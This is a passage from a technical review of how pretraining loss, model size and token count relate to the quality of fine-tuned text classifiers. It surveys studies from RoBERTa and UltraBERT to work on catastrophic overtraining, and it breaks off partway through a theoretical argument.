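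For the standard Transformer, lower pretraining loss went with better classification. Across five sizes, from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters, its loss fell from 2.47 to 1.49 and its SuperGLUE score rose at every step, from 56.9 to 81.5. A developer dividing a budget between N and D would normally stick to one architecture, so the differences between architectures are less worrying than the effect of shape. But the pattern was less regular for the GLU-Transformer, which changes only the feed-forward layers. Going from 248 million to 748 million parameters cut its loss from 1.71 to 1.56, yet its SuperGLUE score slipped from 74.5 to 74.3.

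### Why equal losses can hide different models

Pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, whereas a classifier uses the activations from which the model computes those probabilities. Two models can make the same predictions, and so have the same loss, but have different activations, and one model's activations may be easier to turn into a classifier.

Liu and colleagues used artificial text to isolate this possibility. In one set of experiments, they generated sentences from a random grammar, so they knew the correct probability of every masked token and could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. The classification tasks were to predict hidden grammatical categories in the sentences. They compared two encoders, each with 235 million parameters. They trained one in the usual way and gave the other an extra objective meant to spoil its usefulness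 for classification without changing its pretraining loss.

They also included a hypothetical model whose internal numbers are the correct probabilities, so its pretraining loss is perfect. For each model, they trained only a new output layer and left the rest unchanged, which is called a linear probe.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
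| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with the lowest possible pretraining loss made the worst classifier on both tasks. Nobody would train such a model in practice, but it shows that low pretraining loss does not guarantee internal representations useful for classification. Something else about ordinary training must make its representations useful.

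Liu and colleagues think flatness explains why longer training helped after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the pretraining loss. Even when a model has reached the lowest possible average loss, each new batch of text still changes its parameters, because no model can predict every token. The team proved that, for small learning rates, these changes gradually move the parameters towards flatter solutions without changing the average loss.

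It would also explain why larger models did better. A large network can compute any function that a smaller one can, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. On the artificial grammar, models above 9 million parameters all had almost the same pretraining loss. As model size increased beyond that point, the solutions became flatter, with a measure of curvature falling from 19.8 to 12.6, and the linear probe's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

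If this holds for real text, N and D both directly affect the classifier, and these effects at least partly cancel when the budget is fixed. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

The effect may also not be large in practice. It was clearest in models that had almost reached the lowest possible loss, and getting that close is much harder with real text. The main size comparisons used linear probes, which leave a model's internal representations unchanged, while full fine-tuning can rearrange them. The gain from size was smallest, at 2.0 percentage points, on the most realistic of the three kinds of text, which another language model had written.

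### Fifty models of the same size

More recently, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether pretraining loss can be used to choose between models of equal size trained on real text. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter language model by continuing its pretraining for another 100 billion tokens, varying the learning rate, the mixture of text sources, the filtering of documents and the training objective. The objective was to predict the next token, to fill in missing stretches of text, or both.

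The team fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. Across all 1,225 pairs of variants, the one with the lower next-token perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for questions with documents and 35% for questions from memory. Guessing at random would have picked the better variant more often, and so would always choosing the one with the higher perplexity.

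Much of this is due to the mixture of objectives. Training a model to fill in gaps puts it at a disadvantage in predicting the next token, but seems to prepare it well for fine-tuning. One variant trained only to fill gaps had the worst next-token perplexity of all 50 and a commonsense score of 75.3, while a variant trained only on next-token prediction tied for the best perplexity and scored 69.8. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on gap-filling instead, the model with the lower perplexity was the better one in 61% to 70% of pairs. So the result is partly evidence against judging models by a loss they were not trained on.

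The objective is only part of the explanation, because the learning rate also seems to affect fine-tuned performance in a way that pretraining loss does not capture. Five of the variants trained on the same text, used only next-token prediction, and differed only in learning rate. As the learning rate rose tenfold, their perplexity got slightly worse, from 2.53 to 2.58, while their commonsense score rose from 69.8 to 70.9. The five variants that combined next-token prediction with gap-filling showed the same pattern more strongly, with perplexity going from 2.53 to 2.62 and the score from 70.4 to 73.4. Each setting had only one pretraining run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

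The study shows that a small advantage in pretraining loss can be a poor predictor of task scores when other parts of the training recipe vary. But it again reports task scores, and most of the tasks are not ordinary classification. It also does not compare different splits, because the variants have the same size and number of additional tokens.

### Molecules: size helps, more data may not

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, address more directly how to divide compute between model size and pretraining data, because they varied the two separately. They trained encoders with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols. The training sets contained 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens, and each model went through its training set four times.

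Pretraining loss fell whenever the researchers increased model size, data or training time. They then fine-tuned the models on 36 tasks, seven of them classification and the rest predicting a number. For classification they report ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Like accuracy, ROC-AUC can stay the same while classification loss changes.

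Larger models generally did better after fine-tuning. When predicting which molecules block HIV, ROC-AUC rose steadily from 60.0% for the smallest model to 84.0% for the largest. On some other tasks, the gains stopped at a much smaller model size. On BACE, where the task is to predict which molecules block an enzyme, a model with about 3 million parameters scored 86.9% and one with about 207 million scored 87.2%.

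Additional data helped much less. For a model with 4.87 million parameters, results typically improved as the training set grew from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some results got worse. With the largest training set, fine-tuned performance levelled off before the model had seen all the data once, although pretraining loss kept falling through all four passes. Linear probes tended to get worse as training went on, and in 26 of the 36 tasks a lower pretraining loss went with a worse probe result.

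This is weaker evidence against using pretraining loss to choose the split than it first appears, because the model in the data experiments was very small for the amount of text it processed. Even the smallest training set had over 140 tokens per parameter, and the largest had about 8,700. Sagawa and Kojima also fitted the Hoffmann formula to their pretraining losses. With their constants, and with D taken as the size of the training set, the compute-optimal amount of data for a model of this size is about 4.5 billion tokens, which is close to the point at which the fine-tuned results stopped improving.

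The estimate is rough because the fit used only three training set sizes. But it suggests that pretraining loss was misleading mainly for overtrained models, and that the optimum may have been a sensible choice. In some text encoders, pretraining loss also keeps falling while fine-tuned scores stay flat.

The study also tested the theory that flatter solutions perform better after fine-tuning. As pretraining continued, the solutions became steadily flatter, but fine-tuned performance levelled off and fluctuated. Flatter solutions were associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. Flatness may explain the results on artificial text, but it was not a reliable substitute for pretraining loss in this study.

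### Why results without fine-tuning count for less

Pretraining loss has a much better record with models that nobody has fine-tuned. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 decoders with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They tested the models on 17 tasks by giving them a prompt, sometimes with worked examples. The error rate, averaged over the tasks, followed a simple curve:

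average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss on held-out web text, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results. The error increases with L, as the argument for the pretraining split requires. The curve also fit models trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, so overtrained and compute-optimal models with the same loss had about the same average error.

From runs that used a twentieth as much compute, the team predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error across tasks to within 0.05% of its true value. Predictions of the same model's error on individual tasks were less accurate. They were off by 5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 26% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. A developer who wants a classifier for one task therefore can't count on a prediction as accurate as the one for the average.

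*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2024) gets better predictions for single tasks by adding an intermediate step. It predicts the loss on each task from model size (N) and training tokens (D), then predicts accuracy from that task loss. On four multiple-choice tasks, its predictions for two larger models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The method fits the effects of N and D separately for each task, so it does not assume that general pretraining loss determines accuracy.

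The relation between pretraining loss and other losses also depends on the training data. Gadre and colleagues found that average error was predictable among models trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that the pretraining data and the tokenizer determine the curve relating one loss to another. Changing the model size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a Transformer to the very different Mamba, made little difference.

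This is encouraging for the premise, since a developer choosing a split would usually keep the data and tokenizer the same. But it is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning results, where models with different architectures but the same pretraining loss differed by 19 points on SuperGLUE, and a difference in shape reversed the ranking of two models. One likely reason is that a prompted model answers using the token probabilities it learned in pretraining, so its answers will probably improve when those probabilities do. A fine-tuned classifier discards the output layer that produces those probabilities and uses the model's internal activations instead.

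Zeng and colleagues tested their 50 variants both with prompts and after fine-tuning. On commonsense reasoning, the variant that did better with prompts also did better after fine-tuning in only 57% of pairs. For questions answered from memory, the figure was 47%, no better than guessing. Prompting was a good guide only for questions with retrieved documents, at 77%. If prompted performance is an uncertain guide to fine-tuned performance on the same task, a law that predicts the first may be of little use for predicting the second. Gadre and colleagues did not consider fine-tuning, and they describe the benefit of overtraining for fine-tuned models as an open question.

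### How accurately pretraining loss can choose the split

Pretraining loss predicts classifier quality best among models that share an architecture, a rule for choosing their shape, a training recipe and a dataset. Among these models, over a wide range of losses, the one with the lower loss usually makes the better classifier. When the losses are close, shape, learning rate and other details can matter more than the difference in loss, so the prediction becomes unreliable.

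Pretraining loss changes little near the compute-optimal split. With a budget of 10^21 operations and Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, a model twice or half the optimal size has a pretraining loss about 0.015 nats above the minimum. A model ten times larger or smaller than optimal has a loss 0.16 to 0.18 nats above the minimum.

The standard Transformers that Tay and colleagues tested in 2022 give a rough idea of how much such differences in loss affect classification. Between the two largest, pretraining loss fell by 0.12 nats and the SuperGLUE score rose by 3.2 points. At that rate, a model half or twice the best size would score about 0.4 points lower than one of the best size, and a model ten times too small or too large would score four or five points lower. The comparison is loose because Tay's T5-style models fill in missing text and Hoffmann's predict the next token, so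 the same change in loss may not have the same effect on the score.

The difference in shape between NL12-XXL and NL32-XL changed the score by 3.4 points, in favor of the model with the higher pretraining loss. That is far more than a model loses when its size is halved, and almost as much as it loses when its size is cut by a factor of ten. A developer can therefore use pretraining loss to estimate how large a classifier's base model should be, but to choose between sizes that differ by a factor of two, the developer would have to fine-tune both and compare their classification losses.

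## How classifiers respond to more pretraining tokens

A developer who has settled on a model size still has to decide how much text to train the model on. With N fixed, only one term of the Hoffmann formula can change:

L(D) = (E + A/N^α) + B/D^β

With β = 0.28, each doubling of D removes about 18% of the last term, so more text always lowers pretraining loss, but by less and less. Several teams have trained models on increasing amounts of text to test whether classifiers fine-tuned from them keep improving in the same way, but almost all measured accuracy or another score instead of classification loss.

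### RoBERTa's longer training

In 2019 the standard encoder was Google's BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues argued in *RoBERTa* (2019) that Google had not trained it for long enough. They improved the training procedure and pretrained a 355-million-parameter version of the larger BERT model for 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 updates. Each update covered 8,192 sequences of 512 tokens, according to *MosaicBERT* (2023), so the runs processed between 0.42 and 2.1 trillion tokens.

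| Text collection | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | MNLI accuracy | SST-2 accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 0.42 trillion | 1,200 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| 160 GB | 0.42 trillion | 1,200 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| 160 GB | 1.26 trillion | 3,500 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| 160 GB | 2.10 trillion | 5,900 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, whether a film review is favourable. In SQuAD 2.0, it must find the answer to a question in a passage or recognise that the passage does not contain it.

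All three scores rose with every increase in training. The longest run used nearly 300 times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended, and Liu, Ott and colleagues still expected further training to help. But the gains were small by then, with the last 840 billion tokens raising MNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The comparison with 20 tokens per parameter is loose, because an encoder predicts only the masked tokens, which were 15% of the total in RoBERTa. The longest run still made about 890 predictions per parameter, far more than a compute-optimal decoder makes.

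### How much distinct text a classifier needs

A model can process a trillion tokens by training on a small collection of text many times. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, studied the size of the collection rather than the number of tokens processed. They compared 12 RoBERTa-style models, pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, with the public RoBERTa-Base, whose training text contained about 30 billion words. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is 42 billion tokens, so RoBERTa's longest run must have gone through its text about 50 times.

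The team fine-tuned all the models on five SuperGLUE tasks. On most of them, scores rose fastest above 1 billion words. Only scores on CommitmentBank showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion, and the team thought that models would probably keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text.

The evidence for that forecast was thin. Only one of the pretrained models was trained on more than 1 billion words, so the shape of the curve beyond that point is mostly guesswork. Unlike the others, that model was also trained on news and web pages.

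Zhang and colleagues also came close to plotting classification loss against pretraining data. They used ten tasks that test knowledge of language, such as labelling parts of speech. For each task they froze the pretrained model and trained a small classifier on its internal activations. They cut the labelled examples into 11 portions, trained the classifier on the first i portions, and measured its cross-entropy on the next one. Adding up the results gives a quantity called the codelength:

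codelength = t × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in portion i + 1)

K, the number of labels, was two. The t examples in the first portion, 0.1% of the total, count as pure guesses because no classifier has been trained yet. Every other term is a classifier's loss on examples it had not been trained on. Dividing the codelength by the number of examples therefore gives a held-out classification loss in bits, averaged over classifiers trained on different amounts of labelled data.

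The codelength fell as the pretraining text grew, with most of the fall coming before 100 million words. F1 scores on the same tasks levelled off at about the same point as this loss. The team summarised the trend with an S-shaped logistic curve rather than a power law.

These models were frozen, though, and the tasks test narrower skills than SuperGLUE does. No published work seems to plot loss against pretraining tokens for fine-tuned text classifiers. Henighan and colleagues measured the classification loss of fine-tuned models, but they used images and plotted the loss against model size.

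### A fine-tuned loss that follows a power law

The clearest curve of a fine-tuned loss against D comes from translation. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on up to 131 billion tokens of web text, or about 44 per parameter. They never repeated any text. At intervals they fine-tuned a copy to translate English into German, French or Romanian and measured its cross-entropy on held-out translations. The results followed

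L(D) = E + A/D^α

which is the Hoffmann formula for a fixed model size, with α in place of β. On the fitted curve for German, with 6 million tokens of translations for fine-tuning, going from 13 to 131 billion pretraining tokens cuts the loss by about a fifth.

When the pretraining text included both languages, the exponent α ranged from 0.02 to 1.30, depending on the language and the amount of fine-tuning data. Individual exponents may be imprecise, because the team fitted three constants to the first four points of each curve and used the later points as a test. But the range is so wide that a single exponent seems unlikely to fit all fine-tuned models. If the exponents for classification loss vary as much, the best split of compute could differ between tasks.

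BLEU measures translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. When the model had seen only English in pretraining and then learned to translate into French from a fairly small dataset, BLEU stopped improving and sometimes fell as pretraining continued, while cross-entropy kept falling along the curve.

Translation differs from classification in that the loss is averaged over the tokens of a sentence, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 250,000, and the model keeps its original output layer. The result still shows that a score can stall while the corresponding loss keeps improving, and the same could happen with accuracy and classification loss.

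Isik and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on SuperGLUE and reported task scores but not losses. The scores followed a different formula, (log(A × D^α))^β, with separate constants for each task. This curve rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so it cannot hold indefinitely for accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. The formula may still describe the range they tested, which extends to about twice the compute-optimal ratio.

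### Encoders that stop improving

Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, used many more tokens. They pretrained two encoders, with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and other text, masking 30% of the tokens. During pretraining, they fine-tuned copies of each model on SQuAD 2.0 and on eight GLUE tasks, most of which are classification.

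For both models, the GLUE and SQuAD scores levelled off between 1 and 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining loss continued to fall on both the training text and held-out Wikipedia articles.

| Model size | Tokens per parameter where scores levelled off | Tokens per parameter at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 6,700 to 13,300 | 58,700 |
| 1.3 billion | 770 to 1,540 | 6,800 |

If we count only the masked tokens, the small model saturated at 2,000 to 4,000 predictions per parameter and the large one at 230 to 460. By either count, both models saturated far above 20 per parameter. Sagawa and Kojima's small chemical encoder stopped improving reliably at about 550 tokens of distinct text per parameter, also well above 20.

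The plateau is unlikely to come from careless training. Park and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero before each test, so they never evaluated a model in the middle of its schedule. For every fine-tuning task, they tried six learning rates and varied the number of passes through the data. On the smaller GLUE tasks, where results vary a lot between runs, they took the median result from four random seeds.

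Repeated text is a more plausible cause. The collection held about 1.23 trillion distinct tokens, so the plateau began around the time the models started repeating documents, and by the end they had gone through the collection about seven times. However, models that masked only 3% or 6% of the tokens levelled off later, at 2 to 3 trillion tokens, although they trained on the same collection. This is evidence against repetition as the cause, but it is not decisive, because masking fewer tokens leaves more to learn from a second pass.

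The larger model was almost nine times the size of the smaller one, yet it levelled off in the same range of D. If saturation occurred at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the larger model would have levelled off at almost nine times as many tokens. Two models are not enough to establish a rule, but these results suggest that the saturation point depends much more on the text and the tasks than on model size. In contrast, the compute-optimal D for pretraining grows roughly in proportion to N.

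Larger models did reach higher scores. Park and colleagues also trained encoders of three sizes with other masking rates, giving each enough text to reach its plateau. These are the GLUE averages:

| Tokens masked | Pretraining tokens | 150 million | 380 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 trillion | 88.9 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| 50% | 1 trillion | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

At 15% masking, the largest model scored 2.9 points higher than the smallest, at a stage when more pretraining text would have added almost nothing. Masking fewer tokens also raised the scores. The GLUE tasks therefore did not cause the saturation.

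RoBERTa's scores were still rising slightly at 2.1 trillion tokens, but its last gains on MNLI and SST-2 were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Gains that small might look like a plateau on a graph, so they may not conflict with these results.

Classification loss may have kept falling, or even risen, during the accuracy plateau, but its actual course is unknown. Developers who care only about accuracy can use the plateau to decide when to stop pretraining an encoder. Those who need well-calibrated probabilities, for instance to decide which emails a person should check, would have to measure the loss.

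### Decoders and very long training

Decoders may behave differently. Park and colleagues used six sets of multiple-choice questions to compare their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder, at successive stages of pretraining.

With five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, both models became more accurate as pretraining went on. The team then fine-tuned each version on about 480,000 short-answer examples from many tasks (instruction tuning). After this, the encoder's accuracy levelled off with more pretraining, as it had on GLUE, but the decoder's kept rising.

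The encoder's two curves support the distinction between prompted and fine-tuned results. Longer pretraining made the encoder better at answering from a prompt, but fine-tuning removed most of that advantage. The contrast with the decoder, SmolLM2, is harder to interpret. Another team trained SmolLM2 on a different mixture of text and added more high-quality data towards the end, so its later gains may come partly from better text as well as more of it. Both models also answered by scoring the letters of the options through their vocabulary output layer, whereas an ordinary classifier has a new output layer. Other experiments have found decoders that perform worse after fine-tuning if pretraining goes on too long.

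There is good evidence that decoders without fine-tuning keep improving up to very high ratios of pretraining tokens to parameters. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 decoders with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating text. Neither pretraining loss nor average accuracy on a large set of prompted tasks reached a plateau.

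This contrasts less with UltraBERT than it seems to. Only the 150-million-parameter decoder reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The UltraBERT encoder of the same size levelled off between 1 and 2 trillion, so the decoder's training may have ended before a plateau could appear. The larger decoders stopped at 1,000 tokens per parameter or fewer.

Sardana and colleagues also found that extra tokens helped less than a standard fit would suggest. They fitted the Hoffmann formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to all their runs. Going from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss of a 150-million-parameter model by about 0.8 nats according to the first fit and about 0.6 according to the second. Even the second fit did not describe the longest runs well. A formula fitted near the compute-optimal ratio is therefore unreliable for predicting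 even the pretraining loss of a small model trained on hundreds of times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

### When the extra text is new to the model

The value of more tokens also depends on what the model has already been trained on. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining FinBERT, a Finnish version of BERT, on one collection of text at a time. The collections included laws, news, Wikipedia articles and medical reports on tissue samples.

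Training loss fell steeply on the laws and the medical reports but barely moved on the news, which had been part of FinBERT's original training data. The team explains the difference with the Hoffmann formula for a fixed model size: the model starts on the nearly flat part of the curve for familiar text and near the steep beginning for unfamiliar text. They use the formula only to reason about the curves and say they are not fitting a power law.

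The classification results were broadly consistent with this. With 500 labelled examples, continued pretraining raised the F1 score by about 3 points on Wikipedia articles and by at most half a point on news. Using more text from the same source made little difference in either case. On Wikipedia, the gain was 3.2 points with 9 million tokens and 3.3 points with 22 million.

These numbers come from simple classifiers trained on the frozen model's output. Luisto and colleagues chose this method because, when they fine-tuned the whole model in a few early runs, the original and further-pretrained versions performed about equally well. Full fine-tuning seems to make up for much of what a model didn't learn in pretraining, which may also partly explain why UltraBERT's fine-tuned scores levelled off. The FinBERT runs are only weak evidence for this, since the largest added collection was less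 than 1% the size of the original training text.

### "Still improving" and "compute-optimal"

RoBERTa improved up to 5,900 tokens per parameter, and Sardana's smallest decoder up to 10,000. These results are consistent with the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, because the Hoffmann formula predicts that more text always helps. The recommendation is based on whether extra compute is better used for more text or for a larger model.

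This example uses model sizes and token counts from UltraBERT. Training a model with 150 million parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens takes about 7.9 × 10^21 operations. The table gives the pretraining loss predicted from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants for this run, a run half as long, and two larger models that use the same compute as the full run.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Compute (operations) | Predicted pretraining loss |
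|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4.4 trillion | 4.0 × 10^21 | 2.48 |
| 150 million | 8.8 trillion | 7.9 × 10^21 | 2.46 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.0 trillion | 7.9 × 10^21 | 2.19 |
| 4.6 billion | 0.28 trillion | 7.9 × 10^21 | 2.16 |

Doubling the text for the small model lowers its loss by 0.02 nats, so the model is still improving. A model with 4.6 billion parameters would have a loss 0.30 nats lower for the same compute, so the small model is far from compute-optimal. The constants come from decoders with much lower ratios of tokens to parameters, so the exact losses are not reliable predictions for an encoder.

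The UltraBERT results allow a rough version of this comparison with fine-tuned scores. The 150-million-parameter encoder with 30% masking had a GLUE average of 88.3 after 1 trillion tokens, and judging by the long run, another 7.8 trillion would have added little. The compute used for the long run is enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder on 1 trillion tokens. Park and colleagues trained such an encoder with 50% masking, and it scored 90.7, even though masking that many tokens lowers GLUE scores. At this budget, the larger model trained on less text was the better classifier.

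That comparison rules out extreme overtraining but does not identify the optimal model size. A model of 4.6 billion parameters trained on 0.28 trillion tokens might have scored higher or lower than 90.7. Finding the best size would require an isoFLOP curve of classification loss, which experiments that fix model size and vary D cannot provide, however large D gets.

Saturation at 1 to 2 trillion tokens does not conflict with the pretraining rule at ordinary budgets, because at 20 tokens per parameter a developer would not reach 1 trillion tokens until the model had 50 billion parameters. Training that model would take 3 × 10^23 operations, more than four times the compute of UltraBERT's largest run. UltraBERT first tested its models at 275 billion tokens, or about 1,800 per parameter for the small model and 210 for the large one, so its curves do not show how fast fine-tuned scores rise near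 the compute-optimal ratio.

Saturation matters more to developers who overtrain on purpose. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens after deployment could save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same pretraining loss. The saving depends on extra text making up for the smaller size, which it no longer does on GLUE once the scores level off. With 15% masking, the 150-million-parameter encoder had almost nothing left to gain from more text when it scored 88.9, 1.3 points below the 380-million-parameter encoder.

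## When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Park and colleagues' encoders levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but the extra pretraining did not clearly harm them. Some decoders do get worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining. It occurs when pretraining beyond a certain number of tokens, which they call the inflection point, lowers a model's performance after fine-tuning or some other change to its parameters.

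Longer pretraining can raise a fine-tuned model's loss on its task, which for a classifier is the classification loss, or its loss on general text, which reflects how much of its original ability the model has kept. A company that fine-tunes a model to filter spam cares only about the task loss, because it will never use the model to continue a news article. Most research on overtraining concentrates on general ability, whose decline is usually called forgetting.

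### A public model that got worse

Springer and colleagues first noticed the problem in OLMo-1B, a decoder with about 1 billion parameters. Its developers had released checkpoints, or copies saved throughout pretraining, which Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

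Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The damage depended on the task. When the team trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising, but scores on some text benchmarks fell.

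Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only weak evidence that larger models avoid it, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 per parameter. If the decline begins at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would not reach it until about 17.5 trillion tokens.

The OLMo comparison also has a flaw, which Springer and colleagues point out. All the checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell throughout, so the later checkpoints had seen more text and had also trained at lower learning rates. Either could have caused the decline.

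### Small models fine-tuned as classifiers

To separate the two causes, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own decoders, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, ending at zero. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter model, which was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

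The team fine-tuned each model on classification tasks and on two kinds of specialised text. They tried 27 learning rates and trained for up to four passes through the data, using validation examples to choose the learning rate and when to stop. They then measured the loss on a separate test set and averaged it over three fine-tuning runs.

For classification, they computed the probability the model assigned to each class label's text, adjusted for length. They then reported the perplexity over the classes, which rises and falls with the classification loss. The only real difference from an ordinary classifier is that the model kept its vocabulary output layer. These experiments are therefore among the few that measured something very close to the classification loss of fine-tuned text models while varying D.

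The table gives the results with the best learning rate for each task.

| Fine-tuning data | What the model learns | Loss on the task | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Judge whether a film review is favourable | No rise reported | Eventually rose |
| RTE | Decide whether one passage follows from another | Eventually rose | Eventually rose |
| TREC | Sort questions by the kind of answer they need | Eventually rose | No rise reported |
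| SIQA | Choose answers about social situations | No rise reported | No rise reported |
| GSM8K | Predict the text of worked maths problems | No rise reported | Eventually rose |
| StarCoder | Predict Python code | No rise reported | Eventually rose |

For RTE and TREC, longer pretraining eventually produced a worse classifier, even with a well-chosen learning rate. The MR classifier did not get worse, although fine-tuning on MR increasingly damaged the model's general ability as pretraining got longer. Looking only at the loss on general text would therefore mislead a developer about both MR and TREC.

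Springer and colleagues chose perplexity over accuracy because it is less noisy in small models. A rise in perplexity may mean that the classifiers made more mistakes or that they were more confident in their mistakes. The models were also tiny, and even the shortest run used nearly seven times the compute-optimal number of tokens for the 30-million-parameter model. The experiments therefore establish only that classification loss can rise with D in models that are already well overtrained.

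Longer pretraining may also make encoders less stable during fine-tuning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned versions of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining updates on GLUE classification tasks, including RTE and SST-2. It found that after longer pretraining, a small disturbance during fine-tuning can change the final model more. This finding is about stability, and an unstable model can still have a low classification loss.

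### Why longer training makes a model fragile

Springer and colleagues propose progressive sensitivity as the explanation: the longer a model has trained, the more a parameter change of a given size degrades its performance. They first tested this without fine-tuning, by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring the loss on general text. The same amount of noise raised the loss more with every increase in pretraining tokens.

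Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so a noisy model still benefits from more text. Later, the improvement slows while the sensitivity keeps growing, and the noisy model's loss starts to rise, making its loss curve U-shaped. With more noise, the rise begins after fewer tokens.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The learning rate is a reasonable stand-in for the amount of noise, because the distance the parameters moved was roughly proportional to it and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. At high enough learning rates, the loss on general text fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, and the loss on the task often did too.

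Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the damage with an approximation. After long pretraining, the slope of the general-text loss is close to zero, so for small changes the increase depends mainly on the curvature:

increase in general-text loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

If longer pretraining triples the curvature, fine-tuning can move the parameters only 58% as far for the same damage, since 0.58² is about a third. The learning rate would also have to fall to about 58% of its original value.

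The approximation is rough for larger changes. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to classify news articles, the general-text loss rose much more than the curvature implied. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, it usually rose less than the curvature implied. Curvature is therefore a useful indicator of fragility, but it does not fully determine how much fine-tuning raises the general-text loss.

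Liu and colleagues found that longer training on artificial text gave flatter solutions and better classifiers, which seems to conflict with this. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because models trained on web text rarely get as close to the lowest possible loss as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments did.

### How the learning rate decides which loss rises

A developer can protect a fragile model by fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate, but the model may then learn too little about the task. Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to how the best learning rate for the task changes as pretraining gets longer:

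- If it stays the same, the loss on the task and the loss on general text both eventually rise.
- If it falls slowly, the loss on the task can keep improving while the loss on general text rises.
- If it falls quickly, neither loss rises.

RTE matches the case where the best rate stays the same, and MR matches the case where it falls slowly. TREC fits none of the cases, because its task loss rose without a reported rise in loss on general text. In the scheme, damage to general ability appears first, so TREC suggests that a classifier can get worse in some other way.

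### What the theorem proves

Springer and colleagues also prove that longer pretraining can be harmful in a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network. The network learns to multiply its input by a fixed matrix. The matrix can be broken down into d separate features of different strengths, which the network learns one at a time during pretraining, strongest first. Each unlearned feature of strength s adds s² to the pretraining loss.

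Consider what happens if we add random noise with variance γ² to every parameter. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss, but it also gives the noise another part of the network to disrupt, which adds 2dγ²s. The net change is

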